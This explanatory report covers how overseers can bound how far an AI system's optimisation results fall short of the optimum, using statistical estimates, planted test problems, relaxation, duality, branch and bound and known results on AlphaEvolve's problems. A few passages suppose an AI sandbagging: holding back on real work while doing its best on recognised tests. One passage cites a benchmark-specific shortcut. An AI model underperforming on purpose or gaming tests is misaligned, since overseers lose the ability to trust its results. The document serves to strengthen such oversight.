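The figure of 1 in 22,000 comes from multiplying ten probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent. As with rival searches, ten runs that succeed or fail together count as one, and the confidence would fall from 99.995% to 63%. The results of Sander's fourteen rounds were dependent because Claude saw the best program and the earlier ideas each time. Separate runs of one AI model still share its training, even though they don't share a history in this way.

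If two runs tie for the best objective value, the simple formula estimates the optimum to be exactly that value. The tie may mean that nothing better exists, or only that both runs got stuck at the same local optimum. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* proposes deleting repeated solutions before the fit. Akyüz and colleagues cite the argument that including repeated solutions counts one sample several times, but they also cite a later view that the results need not all be distinct.

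Even fully independent runs can all miss the same solutions. Suppose the delivery company has two depots and the AI system never tries letting a van load at both. The cheapest plan without shared loading costs 995 euros, and the cheapest plan with it costs 900. All ten runs sample only plans without shared loading, so the method can at best estimate the 995. The range of 965 to 1,000 excludes the true optimum, and a thousand more runs would make the wrong answer look more certain. Masuyama and colleagues state formally that the limit of a search's results equals the optimum only if the search can reach the optimum. A system that deliberately held back in every run would create the same kind of false limit.

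An example from Rardin and Uzsoy, in which every pair of 5,000 places is a random distance between 0 and 20 apart, shows how large the error can be. A random tour has 5,000 legs averaging 10 each, so its length averages 50,000, and nearly all tours are within about 1,200 of that. Always going to the nearest unvisited place gives a far shorter tour. With m places left, the shortest leg averages 20/(m + 1), and adding these up gives an average tour length of less than 200. Random tours are therefore poor solutions, although Rardin and Uzsoy conclude that almost any random guess would be a good one. Someone who sampled a million random tours would find them all close to 50,000 and could easily conclude that the optimum was not much lower.

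Researchers often call the lower end of such a range a "statistical lower bound", but it is unproven, so it isn't a bound in the sense defined earlier.

### Test problems built around a known optimum

Evaluators can avoid estimating the optimum by choosing a solution first and building a problem for which it is optimal. They give the system only the problem and can then calculate exactly how far its solution falls short of the optimum.

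Rardin and Uzsoy describe a general way to construct test problems with known optima. The evaluator picks a solution and then sets the costs so that it is also optimal for a relaxation. The relaxation's optimum is a bound and the chosen solution reaches it, so the slack is zero. Researchers have built generators that use this method for the travelling salesman problem and several network problems.

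A well-known example comes from chip design. *Placement* means positioning a chip's modules (small blocks of circuitry) so that the wires between them are short. Chang, Cong and Xie (2003), in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, built test circuits called PEKO ("placement example with known optimal wirelength"). Boese had proposed a similar idea but never carried it out.

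A *net* is a set of modules that need a common connection. Designers commonly estimate its wire length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its modules. Chang and colleagues laid out equal-sized modules in a nearly square grid without gaps. For each net, they picked one of the modules with the fewest connections so far, drew the smallest nearly square block that included it and had room for the net, and connected modules within that block. A net of two modules then has length 1, and a net of three or four has length 2. No arrangement can make any of these nets shorter, so no arrangement can make their total shorter either. In their small example, nine modules have six nets of two, two nets of three and two nets of four:

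optimal wire length = 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14

To make the large test circuits more realistic, the researchers copied the number of modules and the number of nets of each size from 18 circuits originally from IBM. The placement tools received the list of connections but not the original layout. Three came from universities and one, QPlace, from the company Cadence.

| Tool | Average wire length (optimum = 1) | Worst case |
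|---|---|---|
| mPL | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| QPlace | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Dragon | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| Capo | 2.38 | 2.53 |

Even the best tool used an average of 46% more wire than necessary. On circuits ten times as large, the average excess rose to 71% for mPL and 88% for QPlace, counting only the circuits each tool could finish.

These figures describe tools from more than twenty years ago. Later work focused on making the tests more like real chips. The book chapter *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2023) presents one set of circuits with long-distance nets and another with empty space and modules of very different sizes. *Advancing Placement*, an outlook on the field, predicts more benchmarking of progress towards optimality.

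### Whether the results carry over to real problems

Chang and colleagues warned that good results on PEKO might not mean good results on real circuits. Every net in a PEKO optimum connects neighbouring modules, while a real chip may need some long connections even in its best arrangement. A tool's PEKO score could therefore understate or overstate its performance on real circuits, depending on how well it handles purely local ones. Some tools may also accept longer wires to make the chip easier to wire up, which worsens their PEKO score.

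Evaluators could instead use small real problems that an exact method can solve. Rardin and Uzsoy call this one of the most common approaches and their least favourite. A search can examine a large share of all solutions to a small problem, so it may look much better there than on a problem of practical size. Planted problems can be as large as real ones, but building them requires detailed mathematical knowledge of the problem. Rardin and Uzsoy consider it unrealistic to expect such knowledge for more applied problems, which have many special rules. Companies are likely to give AI systems problems of this kind.

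A planted problem can also contain clues to its answer. Chang and colleagues at first left out connections to the *pads*, the chip's fixed contact points, because those connections might hint at where the modules belonged. When they added them in a second set of circuits, the results of mPL and QPlace improved by about a tenth, while those of Dragon and Capo did not improve.

An AI system may find stronger hints than that, because the PEKO method is public and equal-sized modules with no long nets are easy to recognise. A system that recognised them could calculate the optimal wire length by adding up the shortest possible length of each net, and then use a method designed for such circuits. Its score would be real but would reveal little about its work on other chips, much as GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut worked only on KernelBench's usual inputs. A system deliberately holding back on real work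 could also do its best whenever it recognised a test. Its shortfall would then be small on planted problems but large on real ones.

Evaluators can make planted problems harder to recognize by keeping the generator private, copying the sizes and proportions of the company's own problems, and mixing the planted problems with ordinary work. They can also look for signs that results on planted problems don't carry over to real ones. If a system comes within 1% of every planted optimum but a rival search finds delivery plans 10% cheaper than the system's, its planted scores are a poor guide to how far its delivery plans fall short of the optimum.

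## How relaxation, duality and branch and bound produce a bound

Planted problems show exactly how far a system falls short, but only on those problems. To find the most a system could fall short on a problem whose optimum is unknown, an overseer needs a bound on that optimum. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, has several general methods for proving such bounds. A three-item problem is enough to show how the main methods work.

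In the *knapsack problem*, a bag can hold a limited weight, and the objective is the total value of the items in it. Suppose the bag holds 50 kilograms and there are three items:

| Item | Value (euros) | Weight (kg) | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 120 | 30 | 4 |

An AI system returns items A and C, which weigh 40 kilograms and are worth 180 euros. With three items, anyone could find the optimum by trying all eight combinations. A hundred items have about 10^30 combinations, so a practical method has to put an upper bound on the value of every packing without listing them all.

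### Dropping a rule

Suppose the owner may saw items into pieces, and each piece keeps its share of the value. This is a relaxation, because it drops the rule that items must stay whole. The best plan is now to start with the items that are worth most per kilogram. All of A and all of B fit and weigh 30 kilograms together, and the remaining 20 kilograms hold two-thirds of C:

60 + 100 + 2/3 × 120 = 240

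The relaxed problem still allows every packing of whole items, so its optimum is at least as high as the original problem's. No packing of whole items is therefore worth more than 240 euros. The gap between this bound and the AI's packing is 60 euros, or 25% of the bound.

The true optimum is 220 euros, from items B and C, as a search described below proves. The gap of 60 is therefore a shortfall of 40 plus a slack of 20:

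240 − 180 = (220 − 180) + (240 − 220)

The slack depends on which rule we drop. Without the weight limit, all three items would fit and the bound would be 280. This bound is also valid, but its slack is 60 instead of 20.

A relaxation gives a bound only if someone solves it properly. An owner might pack A and C whole and fill the remaining space with half of B, for a value of 230. This solution is feasible for the relaxed problem but not optimal, so its value doesn't prove a bound. In a larger problem, the same mistake could produce a "bound" below the value of a real packing. The overseer therefore needs a proof that no solution to the relaxed problem exceeds 240.

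### A price that limits every packing

*Duality* provides this proof by putting a price on the bag's capacity. Suppose each kilogram of capacity costs 4 euros. Item A then uses 40 euros of capacity and is worth 60, a surplus of 20. Item B uses 80 and is worth 100, also a surplus of 20. Item C uses 120 and is worth 120, leaving no surplus.

The value of any packing is the charge for the capacity it uses plus the surpluses of its items. The charge is at most 50 × 4 euros, because the bag holds only 50 kilograms. The surpluses add up to at most 20 + 20 + 0. Every packing is therefore worth at most

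50 × 4 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 240

The argument also covers packings with fractions of items, since a fraction of an item has the same fraction of its charge and surplus. The price of 4 is a very small *certificate*, which is data that let a simple program confirm a bound without repeating the search. Anyone given the price can confirm the bound with a few multiplications and additions, without knowing how it was found.

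Other prices also produce valid bounds, as long as they aren't negative. If an item's charge exceeds its value, its surplus counts as zero, because a packing can leave the item out.

| Price per kg | Charge for 50 kg | Surpluses of A, B and C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 + 100 + 120 | 280 |
| 3 | 150 | 30 + 40 + 30 | 250 |
| 4 | 200 | 20 + 20 + 0 | 240 |
| 5 | 250 | 10 + 0 + 0 | 260 |
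| 6 | 300 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 300 |

A badly chosen price weakens the bound but never makes it false. The overseer could therefore let the AI system propose the price, then calculate the bound independently. A poor or dishonest proposal would only widen the gap between the bound and the AI's own packing, making that packing look worse.

The same argument works for every linear program. Suppose we choose quantities x1, x2 and so on, none of them negative, and each unit of quantity j is worth cj. There are several limits, such as weight, space or working hours. Each unit of quantity j uses up aij of limit i, and the total available is bi. Now give each limit i a price yi that isn't negative, and set the prices high enough that the charge for one unit of each quantity is at least its value. Then

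total value = Σj cj xj ≤ Σj (Σi yi aij) xj = Σi yi (Σj aij xj) ≤ Σi yi bi

The first step holds because no unit is worth more than its charge. The second adds up the same charges limit by limit instead of quantity by quantity. The last holds because a feasible solution uses no more of any limit than is available. The result that any suitable set of prices gives a bound on every feasible solution is called *weak duality*.

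The relaxed knapsack has one limit on total weight and a limit of one on each of the three items. The weight limit has a dual multiplier of 4, and the limits on A, B and C have multipliers equal to the items' surpluses of 20, 20 and 0. For item A, the weight times 4 plus the surplus is 10 × 4 + 20 = 60, which equals its value. The same is true of B and C.

The *dual problem* is to find the prices that give the lowest bound. For linear programs that have an optimum, the best prices give a bound equal to it, a result called *strong duality*. Cheung and colleagues pointed out that this is why linear programs always have a compact proof of optimality.

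Simple prices may not be enough when items must stay whole. No price per kilogram brings the knapsack's bound below 240, although the optimum is 220. In *Certificates of Optimality and Sensitivity Analysis Using Generalized Subadditive Generator Functions*, Moazzez and Cheung describe more complicated functions that replace prices and do reach the optimum, but they note that finding the right function isn't straightforward. For knapsacks, they combine a price on weight with a much smaller knapsack problem that covers only the items worth more than their charge at that price. In one test with 100,000 variables, a solver took about 73 seconds to find the optimum. The price left 2,227 variables to consider, and confirming the optimum took 0.16 seconds.

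### Splitting the problem

*Branch and bound* removes the slack by splitting a problem into parts and finding a bound for each. Solvers usually split on an item that the relaxation has cut into pieces, here C. Every packing either leaves C out or includes it.

Without C, the bag can hold both remaining items, so the value is at most 160. With C, 20 kilograms of capacity are left. If we allow fractions again, there is room for all of A and half of B, so the value is at most 120 + 60 + 50 = 230. Every packing belongs to one of these two branches, so the overall bound falls from 240 to 230.

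The relaxation has now cut B, so the next split is on B. With both C and B, the bag is full and the value is exactly 220. With C but not B, there is room for A, and the value is exactly 180. Three branches, or *leaves*, now cover every possible packing:

| Leaf | Value |
|---|---|
| Without C | at most 160 |
| With C and B | exactly 220 |
| With C, without B | exactly 180 |

The highest of these figures is 220, so 220 is the optimum. The AI's packing is the best one in the third leaf. The packing's gap has shrunk from 60 to 50 to 40, and the remaining 40 is all shortfall.

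The best solution found so far is the *incumbent*. If the search starts with the AI's packing as its incumbent, it can immediately discard, or *prune*, the branch without C, because nothing there can be worth more than 160. A better incumbent lets the search prune more branches, so a good solution from an AI system can shorten the proof even though it does not by itself show what the optimum is. For the tour of Korean bars, the University of Waterloo team started the search with a limit one second above the length of Helsgaun's best tour. The search could then prune every branch that had no tour shorter than that limit, but it still had to reproduce an optimal tour, which served as a check.

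A search that runs out of time still produces a bound. Stopping after the first split would leave the knapsack with a valid bound of 230, with a slack of 10. In *Safe Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts for Exact Rational MIP*, Eifler and Gleixner (2022) call such proven guarantees a unique selling point of these solvers. Rounding errors can undermine the guarantees, as a later section explains.

### Cutting planes and exploding trees

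The knapsack also has a proof that doesn't require splitting the problem. The three items together weigh 60 kilograms, which is too much for the bag, so every packing of whole items contains at most two. We can therefore add the rule that the bag holds at most two items in total, counting fractions. This rule excludes the relaxed solution, which contains one A, one B and two-thirds of C, or 2.67 items. Since the two most valuable items are worth 100 and 120, the bound falls to 220.

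An extra rule of this kind is a *cutting plane*. It must not exclude any feasible solution to the original problem, and it is useful if it excludes the fractional solution that produced the current bound. Modern solvers add many cutting planes before splitting the problem, and often add more in each branch.

Without good cutting planes, the tree of branches can become enormous. Suppose a bag holds 99 kilograms and there are 100 identical items, each weighing 2 kilograms and worth 2 euros. At most 49 items fit, so the optimum is 98 euros, and a packing that reaches it is easy to find. If fractions are allowed, 49.5 items fit, worth 99 euros. Branching on one item hardly helps, because the relaxation can use a fraction of another item instead. The bound in a branch stays at 99 until the search has put in 50 items, which are too heavy, or left out 51. To prove that 98 euros is optimal, the search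 therefore has to follow every branch at least 50 decisions deep, which makes more than 10^15 branches.

A single cutting plane avoids this search. Dividing the weight rule by 2 shows that at most 49.5 items fit, and since items are whole, at most 49 do. People see this immediately, but a solver has to find the right cutting plane among a great many, and for some problems no short list of them is enough.

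The University of Waterloo's records show how much the size of the tree can vary. The table lists the largest road-map travelling salesman problems the team has solved. A subproblem is one branch of the tree, and the processor time covers only the branch-and-bound search.

| Places | Solved | Subproblems | Processor time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 178.7 |
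| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 200.6 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 90.0 |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 23.4 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 10.2 |

The Korean problem has the most places but by far the smallest search tree. The team spent longer looking for cutting planes, both before the search and in each branch, and compared 16 ways to make each split. The University of Waterloo account leaves open whether the methods were "just lucky on this particular example", since the team can't do enough runs of this size to find out. An overseer who asks for a proof of optimality may also be unable to predict whether it will take a day or a century of processor time.

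### Relaxations for other kinds of problem

*Linear relaxation* is the most common kind. When all the rules are linear but some quantities must be whole numbers, it drops only the whole-number requirement. The fractional knapsack is an example. Solvers handle even very large linear programs quickly, but the bound can be weak when a decision has a fixed cost. Suppose a van costs 300 euros a day, can carry 100 parcels, and is needed for only 10. In the relaxation, the company can rent a tenth of a van for 30 euros, but in reality it must pay 300. A cutting plane that requires at least one whole van would fix this case, but the right rules are harder to find with many vans and depots.

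*Lagrangian relaxation* drops an awkward rule but charges a price for breaking it. In the knapsack, it keeps the items whole, drops the weight limit, and maximises

value + 4 × (50 − weight)

For a packing that obeys the weight limit, the added term is zero or positive, so the expression's maximum is at least the value of every such packing. The maximum is 240, the same bound as before, because the price table above was already a Lagrangian relaxation. The method is especially useful when one rule connects many otherwise separate problems. Suppose 20 electric vans share a few charging points. If the planner replaces the limit on charging points with a price for each hour of charging, it can plan each van separately and add up the results. The planner then adjusts the prices to get the best bound it can.

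*Semidefinite relaxation* replaces yes-or-no decisions with directions in space. A standard example is *Max-Cut*, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. We can label each point +1 or −1 to show its group. A link then counts as (1 − the product of its two labels)/2, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they are the same. The relaxation replaces each label with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, and each product with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can run between groups. With arrows 120 degrees apart, each link counts as 0.75, for a total of 2.25. This is the highest possible total, because the squared length of the three arrows added together is 3 plus twice the sum of the three cosines, and since it can't be negative, the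 cosines sum to at least −1.5. The bound is therefore 2.25, and because the number of links must be whole, this proves that 2 is the optimum. Computers can solve such relaxations to any desired accuracy in reasonable time, although very large ones are slow. The method is called semidefinite because the table of cosines has a mathematical property called positive semidefiniteness.

*Spatial branch and bound* handles curved rules, such as the requirement in Sander's circle-packing problem that the squared distance between the centres of two circles be at least the square of the sum of their radii. The solver replaces each curve with straight or gently curved limits that enclose it. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the solver can replace w = x² with the weaker rule that w lies between x² and x. At x = 0.5, w may then be as high as 0.5, although the correct value is 0.25. Splitting the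 range of x in half gives each branch its own, tighter limits and reduces the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0625. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to McCormick's limits for products of two quantities. Several commercial solvers for whole-number problems have adopted it since 2022.

Bounds for packings are often weak because swapping two circles of the same size gives an equally good packing. The usual kind of relaxation allows the average of any two solutions it allows, so it must allow the average of these two packings, in which both circles have the same centre. The solver must split the problem many times to rule out such overlaps. The number of pairs of circles also grows quickly, from 325 for 26 circles to 6,441 for 114. According to Berthold and colleagues, optimality proofs for packing circles of any size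 into a square to maximise the sum of their radii exist only for trivial cases. But mathematicians know the exact optimum for most problems of fitting up to twenty equal circles into the smallest possible square.

### Bounds for the travelling salesman

In a tour, each link between two places has the value 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The relaxation behind the Korean proof also allows fractions between 0 and 1, but it still requires the values of the links at each place to add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once.

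That rule alone can give a very poor bound. Suppose six towns form two groups of three, with 1 kilometre between towns in the same group and 10 kilometres between towns in different groups. The shortest solution is two separate triangles, which don't form a tour, and it gives a bound of only 6 kilometres. A *subtour rule* requires the links leaving any group of places to have a total value of at least 2, because a tour has to leave the group and come back. The values of all links add up to 6, and at least 2 of this must belong to links between the two groups. The bound rises to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 kilometres, and there is a tour of exactly that length.

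Applying all the subtour rules gives the *Held-Karp bound*, named after Michael Held and Richard Karp, who reached the same value with a Lagrangian relaxation around 1970. They dropped the rule of two links per place and adjusted a weight for each place instead. A problem with many places has too many groups of places to write down a rule for each, so solvers add only the subtour rules that their current solution breaks.

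The *integrality gap* measures how loose this bound can be. It is the largest possible ratio of the optimum to the relaxation's value over all problems of a given kind. Wolsey proved in 1980 that it is at most 1.5 when direct trips are never longer than detours. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) recounts that this figure stood for 40 years until Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered it by 10^−36. Most researchers in the field suspect that the true value is 4/3. Some families of problems have ratios that approach 4/3, but *The Cloven Traveling Salesman* (2025) notes that nobody has found a problem that reaches it.

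If the Held-Karp bound is 900 kilometres, the proven results therefore place the optimum anywhere from 900 to almost 1,350 kilometres. Cutting planes can greatly narrow this range for a particular problem. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour of 71,009 places in China with a length of 4,566,506 and a lower bound of 4,565,452, a gap of about 0.02% of the bound.

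For the much larger World TSP, Nagata's record tour is 7,515,755,912 metres long, 0.047% above the bound of 7,512,218,268. The University of Waterloo team obtained that bound with Concorde, its program for travelling salesman problems.

The record and the bound would let an overseer judge any new tour of the same places. Suppose an AI system returned a tour of 7,590,000,000 metres. It would be at least 74,244 kilometres longer than the optimum, because the optimum is no longer than Nagata's tour, and at most 77,782 kilometres longer, because the optimum is no shorter than the bound. The overseer would know the excess to within about 5% without knowing the optimum.

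### Guarantees for an algorithm instead of an answer

The bound of 240 applies to one knapsack, but theorists have also proved guarantees that cover every problem an algorithm might receive. An algorithm's *approximation ratio* measures how far its solution can be from the optimum in the worst case.

The best-known example is a method that Christofides published in 1976 for travelling salesman problems in which direct trips are never longer than detours. It finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the optimum, and the proof is short:

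1. The method finds the shortest set of links that connects all the places. Removing one link from an optimal tour leaves all the places connected, so this set is no longer than the optimum.
2. Some places now have an odd number of links, and the number of such places is always even. The method joins them in pairs, using the least total distance. An optimal tour that skips all other places visits these ones in some order and can be divided into two alternative sets of pairs. The shorter set is at most half as long as the optimum.
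3. Every place now has an even number of links, so a traveller can use each link once and return to the start. Skipping places already visited turns this trip into a tour and doesn't make it longer.

The total is at most 1.5 times the optimum. Proving this doesn't require computing the optimum, because the proof only compares the links with an optimal tour that must exist.

Goemans and Williamson gave a similar guarantee for Max-Cut in 1995. Their algorithm solves the semidefinite relaxation, then divides the arrows into two groups with a random plane through their common starting point. The plane separates two arrows at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180, cutting any link between them. The relaxation counts that link as (1 − cos θ)/2. In the triangle, each link is cut with probability 2/3 and counts as 0.75, a ratio of 0.889. The ratio reaches its minimum of 0.878 at about 134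 degrees. The algorithm therefore cuts, on average, at least 87.8% as many links as the relaxation's bound, and so at least 87.8% of the optimum. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a simple method that places one point at a time, always in the group that cuts more of its links to earlier points, guarantees only half of the optimum.

For years, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee more than 0.878. Theorists had shown only that guaranteeing anything above 16/17, or about 0.941, was *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that guaranteeing any fixed ratio above 0.878 is NP-hard (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The release also includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and *What the Machine Invented*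 (2026) describes a computer-checkable version of that proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture makes it NP-hard, for many other problems too, to guarantee even slightly more than a semidefinite relaxation does. Unless P equals NP, even much better AI systems can't find fast algorithms that improve the worst-case guarantees for these problems.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out finding and proving a much better solution to a particular problem. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) contains an example. It covers tours in networks where the distance between two places is the number of links on the shortest route. The paper's algorithm always finds a tour at most 89/64, or about 1.39, times as long as the subtour relaxation's value, an improvement on the previous ratio of 1.4. In one small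 network, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 26. The general guarantee would allow a tour of 36, but the calculation for this network guarantees a tour of 27 or less, which is at most one link longer than the optimum.

An AI system that returns only a solution rarely has an approximation ratio. Proving one requires a fixed method that someone can analyse for every possible input, and a language model may approach each problem differently. Nobody knows how to derive a worst-case ratio from the model's parameters, and good solutions to many problems don't rule out a terrible one on the next. If the system instead writes a program, as Google's AlphaEvolve does, mathematicians can try to prove a ratio for that program, though a program that works well in practice can be too complicated to analyse.

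An overseer can get a guarantee from an older algorithm. If a delivery company runs Christofides's method alongside its AI system and always keeps the shorter tour, the result is never more than 50% longer than the optimum. The older method also gives a lower bound on the optimum for each problem. Suppose it finds a tour of 1,200 kilometres and the AI system finds one of 1,000. The optimum can't be less than 1,200/1.5 = 800 kilometres, so the AI's tour is at most 200 kilometres too long. A Held-Karp bound for the same places might be much closer to the optimum, and it would also apply to the AI's tour, however the AI found it.

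## What bounds show about solutions found by AI

A bound applies to every solution, however it was found, so researchers can use the methods of operations research to judge solutions from AI systems. Many of these solutions come from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improved FM Logistic's truck routes. AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs and has its language model rewrite the promising ones. In mathematics, these programs search for a construction, such as a list of circle positions and sizes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) presents AlphaEvolve's results on a large collection of problems.

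### General solvers on AlphaEvolve's problems

In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (January 2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues tried two general-purpose solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP, on three kinds of these problems. The first was Sander's problem of packing circles of any size into a square. The second was to pack equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon. The third was to place points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible.

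The researchers wrote the rules of each problem as formulas and left all of the search to the solver. For 32 circles, the formulas contain 96 unknowns (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) and 496 rules that each keep one pair of circles from overlapping. Hexagons are harder because they can rotate, and for these the researchers used a form of duality. A hexagon is the set of points that satisfy six inequalities, one for each side. For each pair of hexagons, the solver has to find twelve nonnegative multipliers that combine the pair's twelve inequalities into a contradiction, which proves that no point lies inside both hexagons.

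A longer study by Berthold and colleagues in May 2026 gives the time limits. A typical run consisted of 5,000 seconds of local searches from random starting points, then up to 10,000 seconds of global search, all on a single processor thread. For circles in a square, the global search typically took about three seconds to come within 1% of the best known packing.

The table compares the solvers' best results with AlphaEvolve's. The bounds for circles and hexagons come from a simple area argument explained below.

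| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Bound | Gap of the solvers' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 3.19154 | 7.9% |
| 11 hexagons, side of the outer hexagon (lower is better) | 3.93010 | 3.92451 | 3.31662 | 18.3% |
| 12 hexagons, same objective | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 3.46410 | 13.8% |
| 16 points in the plane, squared distance ratio (lower is better) | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | none reported | unknown |
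| 14 points in space, same objective | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | none reported | unknown |

The solvers beat AlphaEvolve on all five problems, but by at most 0.14%, the improvement for 11 hexagons. AlphaEvolve's solutions therefore fell short of the optimum by at least these amounts. For the two problems involving points, no reported bound limits how far from the optimum its solutions could be.

Two of the five researchers, Berthold and Pólik, work for Fair Isaac, which makes Xpress, and the other three help develop SCIP, so they had an interest in showing these solvers at their best. But the results are easy to check, because the researchers tested their solutions with the validation code that AlphaEvolve's developers had published.

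Such small differences require careful checking. Solvers normally let a solution break a rule by about one part in a million, and they tend to use this tolerance to improve the objective. The improvement for 16 points is only 30 times this tolerance in absolute terms. In the May study, the researchers tightened the rules slightly during the search and adjusted the results afterwards, so the final solutions broke no rule in standard computer arithmetic.

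Packing 26 circles has become a common test for AI systems, but two versions of the problem are easy to confuse. Berthold and colleagues set a record of 2.63930 for a rectangle with a perimeter of 4, whose exact shape the solver could choose. The previous record of 2.638 was listed on a website of packings and did not come from AlphaEvolve. For a square, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known value as about 2.635983. Its system, which continues to train a language model while it searches, matched but did not beat the best reported result. The area bound for 26 circles is 2.8768, so the value that several AI systems have reached for the square is 8.4% below the bound.

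### Which problems received useful bounds

At first, the solvers' own bounds for circles were too loose to be of much use. A single circle in a square of side 1 can have a radius of up to 1/2, and the solvers started by allowing every circle that radius at once. For 32 circles, this gives a bound of 16, more than five times the best known sum of radii, and the search lowers it only slowly.

Berthold and colleagues therefore added a rule about area. The circles don't overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1, the area of the square. For a fixed total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. With n circles, each then has an area of at most 1/n and a radius of at most √(1/(nπ)), so

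sum of radii ≤ n × √(1/(nπ)) = √(n/π)

For 32 circles, the bound is 3.19154. The researchers describe this as within 8.57% of their solution, dividing the gap by the solution instead of the bound. Part of the gap must come from the bound being too high, because circles always leave some of a square uncovered, but the argument doesn't show how much.

The formula also applies to the packings in Sander's search. For 102 circles it gives an upper bound of 5.6980, while the old Packomania record was 5.0552. The record for 101 circles had already shown that this 102-circle packing was at least 0.1086 below the optimum. The area bound shows that it was at most 0.6428 below, or 11.3% of the bound.

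For hexagons, the outer hexagon must have at least n times the area of one small hexagon, so its side must be at least √n times as long. The solvers could rarely improve on this bound. In the May study, which covered packings of many regular polygons, they proved optimality for one or two inner polygons and for several cases with up to five. For six or more, they generally did not improve on the area bound, and the median gap averaged 13.0%. For cubes and the other regular solids, they improved the bound only for one or two inner solids, and the median gap averaged 26.7%.

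A gap of this size can occur even when the solution is optimal. Thirteen hexagons of side 1 fit into a hexagon of side 4 in an obvious arrangement that nobody has improved, and Berthold and colleagues consider it most likely optimal. Area gives a lower bound of 3.606 on the side length, so the gap is 10.9%. If they are right, the whole gap exists because the bound is too low.

The January paper calls the solvers' bounds "a key differentiator" between solvers and improvised search methods, but omits them for lack of space. On these packings, the solvers' main advantage over AlphaEvolve was finding slightly better solutions. Beyond the smallest cases, most of what anyone can prove about how far the solutions still are from the optimum comes from a few lines of geometry.

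### A narrow gap: the minimum overlap constant

Mathematicians have much better bounds for some of AlphaEvolve's other problems, such as the *minimum overlap problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The goal is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most frequent difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible.

Splitting the numbers 1 to 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, so the highest count is 2. Splitting them into {1, 4} and {2, 3} lowers the highest count to 1 because each difference occurs only once. As n grows, the lowest achievable count approaches a fixed multiple of n. This multiple is about 0.38, but nobody knows its exact value.

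A solution for large n is a *step function*, which divides the range of numbers into stretches and specifies the share of each stretch that belongs to A. Every valid step function gives a value that the constant can't exceed. The online history *Erdős minimum overlap constant* lists the values up to early 2026, and the last row of the table adds newer ones.

| Year | Best solution | Bound | Gap |
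|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.4 | 0.356393 | 12.2% |
| 2016 | 0.380927 | 0.356393 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 0.380927 | 0.379005 | 0.51% |
| 2025 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.51% |
| October 2026 | 0.380862 | 0.37912 | 0.46% |

The gap shrank most in 2022, although nobody found a better solution that year. White (2023), in *A new bound for Erdős’ minimum overlap problem*, raised the bound using a relaxation that a computer can solve. This proved that at least 92% of the 2016 gap had been slack in the earlier bound. Anyone who had judged the solution by its 6.9% gap would have badly underestimated it.

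AI systems then improved the solution in small steps. AlphaEvolve lowered its value by 0.000003. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reached 0.380876 by training the language model further during the search. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.380862 without further training, by having the model keep notes on coding mistakes and successful ideas.

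AI agents have also improved the bound. In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, Kim and Pilanci (2026) used two Claude Opus 4.6 agents. A coding agent looked for extra rules to tighten White's relaxation, and a theory agent checked each rule's proof and searched for counterexamples. A person then reviewed the result and removed unnecessary rules.

White's relaxation describes a division of the numbers by a list of averages, namely its Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the share belonging to A rises and falls in waves of different lengths. Some lists that satisfied White's rules did not correspond to any real division, because the share would have had to be below 0 or above 1 somewhere. The agents found two rules that exclude many such lists. If the share f is never negative, then multiplying it by the square of any combination of waves and adding up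 over the whole range can't give a negative result:

∫ f(x) × |combination of waves at x|² dx ≥ 0

The same is true of 1 − f, the share belonging to B. Both conditions can be written as semidefinite constraints on the Fourier coefficients. Every actual division satisfies them, so the relaxation still covers all of them. Kim and Pilanci also divided the possible values of three of the averages into small boxes and bounded each box separately, as in branch and bound. The lowest of these bounds is 0.37912.

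This raised the bound by 0.000115, while all the AI systems together have lowered the value of the best known solution by 0.000065 since 2016. AI has therefore narrowed the gap between the two more by raising the bound than by finding better solutions.

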